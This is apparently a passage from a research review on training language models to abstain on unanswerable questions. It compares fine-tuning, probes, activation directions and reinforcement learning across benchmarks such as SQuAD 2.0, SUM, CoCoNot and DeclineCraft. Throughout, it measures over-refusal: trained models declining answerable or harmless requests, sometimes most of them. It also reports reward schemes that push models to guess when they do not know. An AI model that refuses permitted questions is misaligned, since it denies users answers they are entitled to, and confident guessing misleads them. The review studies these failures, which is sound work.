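This method differs from R-Tuning in both its labels and its filter. Comparing it with Probe-Tuning comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, because Probe-Tuning also takes its labels from a probe but keeps the borderline questions. An and colleagues report one F1 score for answering known questions and another for declining unknown ones. Each combines the share of relevant questions the model handles correctly with the share of such responses that are appropriate. On TriviaQA, the filter raised the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is pulled toward the lower one, from 75.7 to 77.1 for Llama 3 and from 73.3 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. With probes that read the activations after the model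 had answered, the gains were 3.3 points for Llama 3 and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B.

Qwen's score for answering rose from 75.0 to 77.7 and its score for abstaining rose from 71.7 to 77.4, so it didn't simply exchange one kind of error for the other. But a better-placed cutoff can also raise both scores, and keeping only the clearest quarter of the questions may move the cutoff by changing the class ratio. The filter also removes borderline questions from training, though users will still ask them.

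*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps these questions but gives less weight in training to those the model answers less reliably. After this training, the model attached "I don't know" to 21.6% of its correct answers on the medical question bank MedQA, compared with 75.3% after R-Tuning. On the science question bank SciQ, the figures were 3.7% and 44.4%. Overall accuracy was one or two points lower than with R-Tuning.

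The weights probably don't explain all of the improvement, because this method also adds "I don't know" markers to fewer training examples. It marked a question unknown only if all five replies were wrong, which was true of 14% of the SciQ questions. The paper's distribution of success rates implies that a single reply would have been wrong about 35% of the time. If the R-Tuning version used one reply per question, as the original did, its ratio of unknown to known questions on SciQ was about three times as high, which alone would make a model more cautious.

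### Refusals that spread to other questions

Training a model to decline one kind of question can also make it decline others. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues measured this in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), using questions about time. They had a large Llama 3 model write the questions from news articles. About 2,000 questions concerned events after the model's training data ended or were unclear about the time they referred to, and the target reply was a refusal. About 2,000 others gave a date and concerned earlier events, and the target was an answer. They added these questions to Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with hardly any refusals, and fine-tuned a smaller Llama 3 model on the combined data.

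When Jain and colleagues added only the refusals, the model began to decline about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. They also tested it on CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, such as incomplete questions and requests for its personal feelings. The model declined about 50% of the CoCoNot questions unrelated to time, up from 40%. Adding 200 refusals was enough to raise both rates. But neither rate rose when they added one answerable question about time for every refusal.

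The extra refusals on CoCoNot were an improvement, but most of those on TriviaQA probably were not. The matched questions prevented the extra refusals on both datasets, whether or not they were useful. Adding these questions reduced the share of refusals among questions about time from nearly all to about half. Their effect can't have come mainly from changing the overall ratio of refusals to answers, because Alpaca already contained far more than 2,000 answered instructions.

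However, dates could become a shortcut, as in K2-Horizon's data, if most of the answerable matched questions contain a date and fewer of the unanswerable ones do. An answerable question without a date and an unanswerable one with a date would test whether the model relies on dates.

A smaller number of matched questions also helped in another experiment, in which Jain and colleagues added about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals to UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. They tested the model on 379 acceptable requests that resemble ones it should decline. It declined 1.3% of them when trained on UltraChat alone and 31.8% when the refusals were included. Adding about 1,000 acceptable requests to the training data, one for every ten refusals, reduced this to 18.2%. The model should also decline incomplete questions, but the share it declined fell from 92.4% to 86.6%. It became slightly more likely to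 decline two other kinds of question.

The marker in the paper's title starts each training reply and shows whether a refusal or an answer follows. Adding it further reduced the share of acceptable requests the model refused, to 13.3%, and increased correct refusals in all five CoCoNot categories. An operator can also set how probable the refusal marker must be before the model refuses. A 10% cutoff increased correct refusals but raised the share of acceptable requests refused to 22.8%.

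Recent work on harmful requests has found a similar benefit from examples near the boundary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse certain requests for political persuasion, and found that adding paired harmless requests reduced over-refusal but also slightly reduced correct refusals. Training order can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models trained to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline unknown questions lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both. Two developers could therefore use the same refusal data and get different amounts of over-refusal.

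### Unanswerable questions with and without their passages

Jain and colleagues changed which answerable questions accompanied the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, kept every question and label the same and changed only the text supplied with the unanswerable questions. For example, one SQuAD 2.0 question about the Western Bloc is paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. One version of the training data includes this passage, and the other leaves it blank. Answerable questions keep their passages in both versions.

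The researchers trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They then applied Platt scaling to both versions, using the same labelled examples with all the passages present, and tested the probes on new articles and documents. RepLiQA, the other dataset, has questions about invented documents, so models can't have learned the answers beforehand. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

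| Dataset and model | AUROC, passages kept | AUROC, passages removed | Brier, passages kept | Brier, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.099 | 0.121 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.042 | 0.064 |

Moving the cutoff can't close the AUROC gap between the two probes, because AUROC depends only on how each probe ranks the questions, and the cutoff doesn't change the ranking. The SQuAD test had 656 questions of each kind, which gives about 430,000 pairs containing one of each. For Qwen, the probe trained without passages put about 10,000 more of these pairs in the wrong order than the other probe did.

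A likely reason is that the probe trained without passages can learn to detect whether a passage is present. That separates its training examples almost perfectly but is useless when every question comes with a passage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that they can't be sure of this, because deleting a passage also changes the prompt's content and length.

They also used the probes to decide whether to keep or suppress answers the models had already written for 11,873 SQuAD questions. With no answers suppressed, Qwen's F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 81.5. The probe trained on full passages raised it to 82.7, while the probe trained on blank passages lowered it to 78.7. The full-passage probe kept more correct answers than the blank-passage probe, but it also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, so it could be the worse choice if errors have serious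 consequences.

The RepLiQA results are weaker evidence of whether the models understood the passages. A classifier given only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.982, so most labels can be predicted from the wording. A word-count classifier that also used the passages outperformed both models' probes when the researchers gave the two classes equal weight. Like the probes, it improved when they kept the passages in training, so the effect isn't specific to activations. On SQuAD, by contrast, the simple text classifiers were right only 51% to 54% of the time.

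Keeping the passages didn't always help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also combined each probe's score with a measure of how likely the model was to write the abstention reply. With the combined score, two probes did very slightly worse on SQuAD when trained with passages. One was on Qwen's final layer, and the other was a Gemma probe that used the average difference in activations between the two classes instead of logistic regression.

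In a smaller experiment, the answerable examples contained a background and a relevant fact, and the unanswerable ones contained either the background alone or the background plus an irrelevant sentence. When the unanswerable training examples were backgrounds alone, Qwen's probe was right 64% of the time on new scenarios. Resetting the cutoff raised this to 90%. A probe trained on unanswerable examples with irrelevant sentences reached 97%. Here too, word counts alone could identify nearly all the answerable examples.

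### Reinforcement learning on answerable mathematics

Reinforcement learning should reduce what Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict, because the grader scores the current model's replies. *KARL* makes a related criticism of fine-tuning, that its labels are fixed and must be made separately for each model. But if every training question has an answer, reinforcement learning can remove a model's willingness to abstain.

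In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that training on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition maths problems, could reduce a model's refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They call this loss the hallucination tax.

To counter it, they created SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit DeepScaleR problems so that they had no answer. The model could delete a condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, refer to something not in the problem, or remove the question itself. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 now mentions only "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the edits correct, so roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" labels may be wrong. The two checkers agreed only moderately.

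Song and colleagues then trained each model twice, once on ordinary problems and once with 10% of them replaced by SUM problems. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined after training.

| Model | SUM test, 0% → 10% SUM | UMWP, 0% → 10% SUM | SelfAware, 0% → 10% SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 |
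| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 |

On four sets of answerable maths problems, the models' accuracy changed by between -5 and +2 percentage points. On a fifth set, which had only 40 problems, it fell by between 3 and 10 points.

The reward explains why training on answerable problems discourages abstention. It is the same as K2-Horizon's reward, but without the 0.25 points for declining a question that has an answer. If every problem has an answer, declining can therefore never score higher than guessing, as under ordinary exam scoring. Even if 10% of some recognisable kind of problem is unanswerable, answering scores higher on average whenever the model has more than an 11% chance of solving the answerable ones. The reward therefore encourages a model to detect missing information, but also to guess at any problem it identifies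 as complete, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Song and colleagues conclude that SUM teaches models to reason about the limits of their knowledge, and that this extends to factual questions. The SelfAware results are weak evidence for the second claim because they cover only the dataset's unanswerable questions. All five tests of answerable questions were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also started to decline ordinary factual questions.

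The smallest model may have learned so little because it rarely wrote "I don't know" during training, which would have left few refusals to reward. *Abstain-R1* reduces this risk by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions before applying reinforcement learning with SUM.

The refusals may also depend on the prompt. Song and colleagues added an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included such an instruction in half of the training prompts. Without it in any of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model and dataset were different from Song's, but the result shows that a model can learn to abstain only when told that it may.

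### Tracing abstention to individual examples

All these experiments change hundreds or thousands of questions at once. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find the individual examples that make a model abstain. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of an example $z$ is

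$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how probable abstaining replies to 300 held-out questions are under the model, and $L(z)$ is the model's error on the example. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would make abstention more likely.

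One example with a positive score is a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, followed by a refusal to give one for a fictional character. An example with a negative score is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after changing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the replies in those examples worked much better. Replacing the replies with refusals made the models abstain more, and replacing them with answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

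A developer who finds a few badly chosen questions may therefore gain little by deleting them, perhaps because many other examples have a similar effect, whereas rewriting a reply pushes the model in the opposite direction. The comparison with random examples also suggests that a label's effect depends on the question. Similarity to the activations of unanswerable questions did not alone identify the most useful replies to rewrite, perhaps because many of the most similar questions already had refusals as replies.

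The additional refusals were mostly on the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues had used to select the examples, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. Refusals increased less on subjective and underspecified questions. Rewriting random examples increased refusals more broadly. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with harmful requests, rewriting the selected replies as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

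Influence scores can't show why an example matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests influence functions by adding examples with a chosen property and training models with and without them. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have that property. Some may share another feature with the test question, such as its topic. If every astronomy question in a dataset were paired with a refusal, a high score might reflect astronomy more than uncertainty.

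### Which sources researchers have varied

The most controlled experiments use questions from exam and quiz banks. Zhu and colleagues, An and colleagues and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* changed how they selected, labelled or weighted these questions, while keeping the starting model the same. Song and colleagues varied whether the training data included edited exam problems. None of them varied how quiz setters chose the original questions, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of leaving out obscure subjects or questions without short answers.

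Some controlled experiments have tested training questions drawn from document archives. Jain and colleagues varied whether the training data included answerable questions from earlier articles alongside refusals about news events. Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied whether unanswerable questions kept their passages, but they trained probes, so their results don't show how much removing the passages would affect a fine-tuned model.

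These experiments use archives of unanswered questions only for testing. Amayuelas and colleagues trained a model on Known-Unknown Questions, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote the unknown questions, but they compared it with the untrained model. That comparison measures the effect of the training as a whole and can't isolate the effect of how they chose the questions. To isolate that effect, a developer could train one model on overlooked forum posts and another on problems that specialists consider open, with the same known questions and the same ratio of known to unknown questions in both sets.

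None of these experiments varied expert refusals. The nearest evidence comes from Natural Questions, where Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave annotators' "no answer" marks less weight in one system and left them out of another. Those systems searched a page for answers, and their designs differed in other ways. A direct test would give the same questions to a group of experts and to a model, then train one copy of the model on the experts' refusals and another on the model's own failures. Both training sets would need the same questions and the same number of "unknown" labels, so that any difference between the copies came from which questions had those labels.

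## Tests on question sources absent from training

Researchers can use questions from one source to train a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, then test it on questions from a source it hasn't seen. This takes less work than changing the training data. The model should still abstain correctly if its decisions depend on what it knows, but it should fail if they depend on the topics, wording or format of the training questions.

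A failure can be a ranking error or only a threshold error, which a new cutoff would fix. Either can lower accuracy at a fixed cutoff, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong thing.

### A trivia classifier on arithmetic, code and stories

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that it would answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". The model first answered each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the classifier learned to predict the model's success rate. Like a probe, the classifier reads the activations at the end of the question, but the researchers also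 trained the rest of the model along with it.

They then tested the classifier on arithmetic, writing Python functions, LAMBADA (a story-completion task) and GSM8K (maths word problems). They also trained a second classifier on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four sources | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four sources |
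|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, perhaps because long numbers make a hard sum easy to recognise. It did little better than guessing on stories.

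Its probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On arithmetic, it ranked 93% of pairs correctly, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier trained partly on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every story a low P(IK), so its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A model that abstained whenever P(IK) was below 50% would have declined many stories it could complete.

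Most of the second classifier's gains are on sources it was trained on. The exception is GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752. This suggests that training on several sources helps with new ones, but the relevance of the added sources may matter more than their number, since arithmetic and code resemble maths problems more than trivia does. The extra sources didn't fix calibration on GSM8K, where the trivia classifier was mostly underconfident and the second classifier was overconfident.

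A classifier can also transfer by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. The classifiers had therefore learned something specific to their own model, but not much. When the researchers trained both models to predict which questions A could answer, B did as well as A, with an AUROC of 0.863.

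The effect of adding relevant text is better evidence that the score responds to available knowledge. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the classifier had been trained only on questions alone. Extra text doesn't always raise P(IK); hints taken from a different maths problem lowered it.

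### Moving a score to new passages

Later studies separate the score from the cutoff more directly. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used four datasets in which a passage may or may not contain the answer: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and edited versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Like Itai and colleagues, they took the average difference in a model's activations between unanswerable and answerable questions, which gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The score for a new question with activations $\mathbf{h}$ is

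$$\frac{\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

and the question counts as unanswerable if its score exceeds a threshold. They calculated a direction for each layer and for several positions in the prompt, added each one to the activations, and kept the one that most increased the probability of abstaining. For comparison, they trained an ordinary logistic regression classifier.

The classifier did slightly better on questions from its training dataset, catching 87% of the unanswerable ones with a Llama model, compared with 84% for the direction. On unseen datasets, the classifier's catch rate fell by an average of 30.2%, and the direction's by 7.4%. The direction also had a higher average F1 on three of the four datasets, by 1.8% to 11.9%, but the classifier's was higher on MuSiQue, by 8.4% to 12.2%.

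Lavi and colleagues then reset the direction's threshold using labelled questions from the new dataset. This brought the direction within 2.6%, on average, of one calculated from that dataset's own training questions. They conclude that where the direction had seemed to transfer badly, the problem was the decision boundary rather than the signal. They reset the threshold only for the direction, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier's losses had the same cause.

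The directions also worked to some extent on other kinds of unknown question. Resetting the threshold raised the F1 scores of directions from the four passage datasets on SelfAware from 46–57 to 71–79. On CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises, they reached only 59–62. The SelfAware result is more encouraging than the transfer between SelfAware and KUQ, because the passage datasets couldn't have trained the directions to separate quiz questions from Quora questions. The directions might still happen to respond to that difference in style.

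The researchers examined 100 apparent misclassifications of questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions and judged the label wrong in 26 of them.

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with trained methods that are closer to fine-tuning. It compared its direction, which leaves the model unchanged, with a small network that edits the model's activations and with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. All three methods used the same prompt, which asked whether the passage contained enough information, and exactly half of the questions in every dataset were unanswerable. The table shows the share of correct decisions for Qwen2.5-7B.

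| Method | Same dataset | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 71% | 71% |
| Direction | 83% | 80% |
| Trained editing network | 84% | 68% |
| LoRA | 91% | 69% |

LoRA was the best method on the dataset it was trained on, but on an unseen dataset it was slightly worse than no training. For example, the untrained model judged 86% of SQuAD questions correctly, and LoRA training on RepLiQA reduced this to 69%. The pattern was similar in three other models.

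Another result suggests that the trained versions learned how researchers had built a dataset. The study uses two versions of MuSiQue, one curated and one full. When trained with LoRA on the curated version, the model was right 94% of the time on that version but only 57% on the full one. When trained on the full version, it reached 82%, so it could learn the task. The class ratio was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the drop.

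Luo and colleagues conclude that developers should use a model's activations to decide when it abstains, and never train that decision. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the activation direction got a new cutoff for each dataset while the trained methods kept their old ones. The trained methods could therefore have done worse because of bad rankings, bad cutoffs or both. Lavi and colleagues' results with fixed thresholds suggest that the direction has a real but smaller advantage.

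The new cutoff was also unusually easy to choose. The researchers used the median score on the new dataset, which requires no labels but works only because half of the questions were unanswerable. If 10 of every 100 users' questions were unanswerable, a median cutoff would still decline 50, including at least 40 of the 90 answerable ones, for an over-refusal rate of at least 44%.

### From questions about dates to other subjects

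A fine-tuned model has to set its own cutoff as well as rank the questions. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a document, and some questions have no correct answer. For example, the right reply to a question about who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 is "No Answer", because she had already divorced her husband.

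The training questions came from the easier half of TimeQA. These tests used SQuAD 2.0, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense reasoning). The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined, calculated from the published counts.

| Model and training | SQuAD 2.0 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 83 | 8 | 15 |
| 1.5 billion, fine-tuned | 69 | 12 | 18 |
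| 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 69 | 17 | 14 |

Zhou and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the easier questions consistently increased correct refusals in both models, but their counts show that the smaller model's correct refusals on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 1,052.

The SQuAD results suggest that training taught the models how often to refuse more than how to recognise unanswerable questions. Before training, the smaller model refused far too often and the larger one hardly refused at all. After the same training, both refused 69% of the unanswerable questions. The share of refusals that were correct fell from 91% to 76% for the larger model and rose from 55% to 61% for the smaller one.

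Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on the new subjects, and the reward probably explains much of this. The model earned 1 point for correctly replying "No Answer" and up to 2 points for a correct answer. Suppose it can't tell which questions are unanswerable, and that a share $q$ of them are. If it answers an answerable question correctly with probability $p$, then answering is worth $2p(1-q)$ on average and abstaining is worth $q$. Answering is better when

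$$p > \frac{q}{2(1-q)}$$

In the easier half of TimeQA, 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is above about 7%. Partial credit for overlapping words lowers this threshold further. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the threshold rose to 50%, and the model began to abstain on everything. The near-total loss of abstention on SQuAD could therefore come more from the class ratio and the reward than from the subject of the training questions.

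### Pooled scores and separate sources

*AbstentionBench*, the collection of 20 datasets from the first section, covers many sources, and the reason to abstain varies by dataset. Besides Known-Unknown Questions, SQuAD 2.0 and UMWP, it includes questions with false premises, medical cases with missing details, and questions about people that a model could answer only by relying on a stereotype. The paper's main finding is its subtitle, *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. But models' abstention rates differed so much between datasets that an average over all 20 might not describe any of them well.

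Averaging results across question sources can hide small gains on sources absent from training. *Abstain-R1* trained a model on questions from 12 of the *AbstentionBench* datasets and from SUM, the edited maths problems. It tested the model on new questions from the same 13 sources and on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set from other sources. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9% to 68% on the familiar sources, but only from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA.

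Abstain-QA combines MMLU exams, PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure people and things) and questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. The table shows the percentage of questions declined before and after training.

| Source | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.0 → 14.6 | 4.6 → 2.6 |
| PopQA | 35.8 → 60.6 | 8.6 → 12.0 |
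| Carnatic music | 39.7 → 45.5 | 35.4 → 38.9 |
| All three | 30.0 → 40.1 | 15.3 → 16.8 |

PopQA accounts for about four fifths of the overall gain. The model also got better at choosing which PopQA questions to decline, since correct refusals rose by 25 percentage points and over-refusal by only 3. This is probably the most convincing example here of a fine-tuned model's abstention generalizing to a new source.

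The results on the other two sources are less encouraging. On Carnatic music, refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions rose by similar amounts, so the model mostly became more cautious. Both before and after training, it declined nearly as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. On MMLU, correct refusals fell slightly, although the paper's text describes an increase. The model also declined fewer answerable MMLU questions, so training did help in that respect.

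*Abstain-R1* also reports that refusals rose from 82% to 91% on SelfAware, which it presents as a benchmark the model had never seen. But the training data included Known-Unknown Questions, and a classifier that only counts words can transfer between that dataset and SelfAware. The original model's refusal rate was also already high, which left little room for improvement.

### The cost on answerable questions

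A model can score well on unanswerable questions from any new source by refusing all kinds of questions more often. *DeclineCraft* tests for this with both unanswerable and answerable questions about Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new items. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern things that appeared on the game's wiki after 31 March 2025, and its 700 answerable questions come from earlier pages. The model receives five passages from the earlier wiki and can also use anything it remembers. One unanswerable question is how much protection copper horse armor gives. The earlier wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so the model should say that it doesn't have the information.

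The benchmark includes three models already trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, while the Qwen model it started from did so on 35.7%. But Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. If these rates apply to all 1,000 questions, it correctly declined about 268 questions and declined about 395 that it should have answered.

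Part of the problem may be that Trust-Align and the benchmark use different rules for when a model should abstain. According to *DeclineCraft*, Trust-Align requires models to answer only from the supplied documents, so a model should decline if the answer isn't in them, even if the model remembers it. *DeclineCraft* counts that as over-refusal. It argues that a model should abstain only when both the documents and its own knowledge fall short, because systems that look up documents can combine the two. It also reports that telling ordinary models to use only the supplied text made them decline many answerable questions.

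The different rules probably don't explain most of Trust-Align's refusals. For 91% of the answerable questions, the standard search gave the model the passage containing the answer. At most 63 of the 700 questions lacked that passage, so Trust-Align must have declined more than 300 questions despite having the passage. Some of those questions may also need a second fact from elsewhere.

All three specially trained models, including Abstain-R1, abstained more on unanswerable questions and attempted fewer answerable ones than the models they were trained from. None clearly beat the ordinary models' best combination of these two rates. This suggests that the training mostly made them more cautious rather than much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Still, some of the ordinary models are more than 20 times as large, so matching them isn't a poor result for a model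 with 3 billion parameters.

### Model size, prompts and definitions

The successful transfers mostly involve scores, such as P(IK) on arithmetic or a direction with a new cutoff. The failures mostly involve fine-tuned models that had to decide for themselves whether to abstain, with PopQA as the main exception. One possible explanation is that the signal remains usable on a new source, but training ties the cutoff to the original one. Several other differences between the experiments could also produce this pattern.

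Kadavath and colleagues found that AUROC on unseen sources generally rose as their models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, so the failures of a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not apply to larger ones. However, *DeclineCraft* found no significant relation between size and correct abstention across 20 models, although larger models answered more accurately. These findings are compatible because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks questions, while a count of refusals also depends on how cautious the model is.

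The prompt can affect abstention as much as training does. In *DeclineCraft*, supplying five passages raised correct abstention from 17% to 56% on average, with no change to the models. Letting the models ask for more passages lowered it to 46%. Each question comes with a short story about a player, and removing the story raised correct abstention in all ten models tested. If a transfer test changes the prompt format along with the question source, researchers could easily mistake such effects for a failure to generalise. *DeclineCraft*'s comparison of Abstain-R1 with its starting model has this weakness, because the two models used different prompt templates.

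Definitions of "unknown" also differ. For the trivia classifier, an unknown question was one the model tended to get wrong. For the directions, it was one whose answer was missing from the passage, and for SelfAware, it is one nobody could answer. A model trained to decline when a passage lacks the answer hasn't necessarily failed if it guesses on trivia questions, because it wasn't trained to decline those.

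Whether a reply counts as correct can depend on the dataset. Asked about the copper horse armor, one Qwen model replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and that it therefore gave no protection. *DeclineCraft* counts this as an error because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist. On a dataset of questions with false premises, denying that an unfamiliar item exists would often be correct, so training on such data might encourage this error. When the researchers counted these denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieved passages held, but those about step-by-step reasoning and newer models changed.

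The experiment by Luo and colleagues avoids most of these problems. It compares methods on the same model with the same prompt, definition and class ratio, so the fall in LoRA's accuracy from 91% to 69% must come from the change of dataset. The fine-tuned model may rank the new questions badly, or it may only need a new cutoff. Researchers could find out which by adjusting it the same way as the direction, setting the cutoff for each new dataset at the median difference between the model's scores for "enough information" and "not enough". If accuracy returned to about 90%, a developer could fix the model by setting its cutoff on a sample of users' questions. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the model would need different training data.
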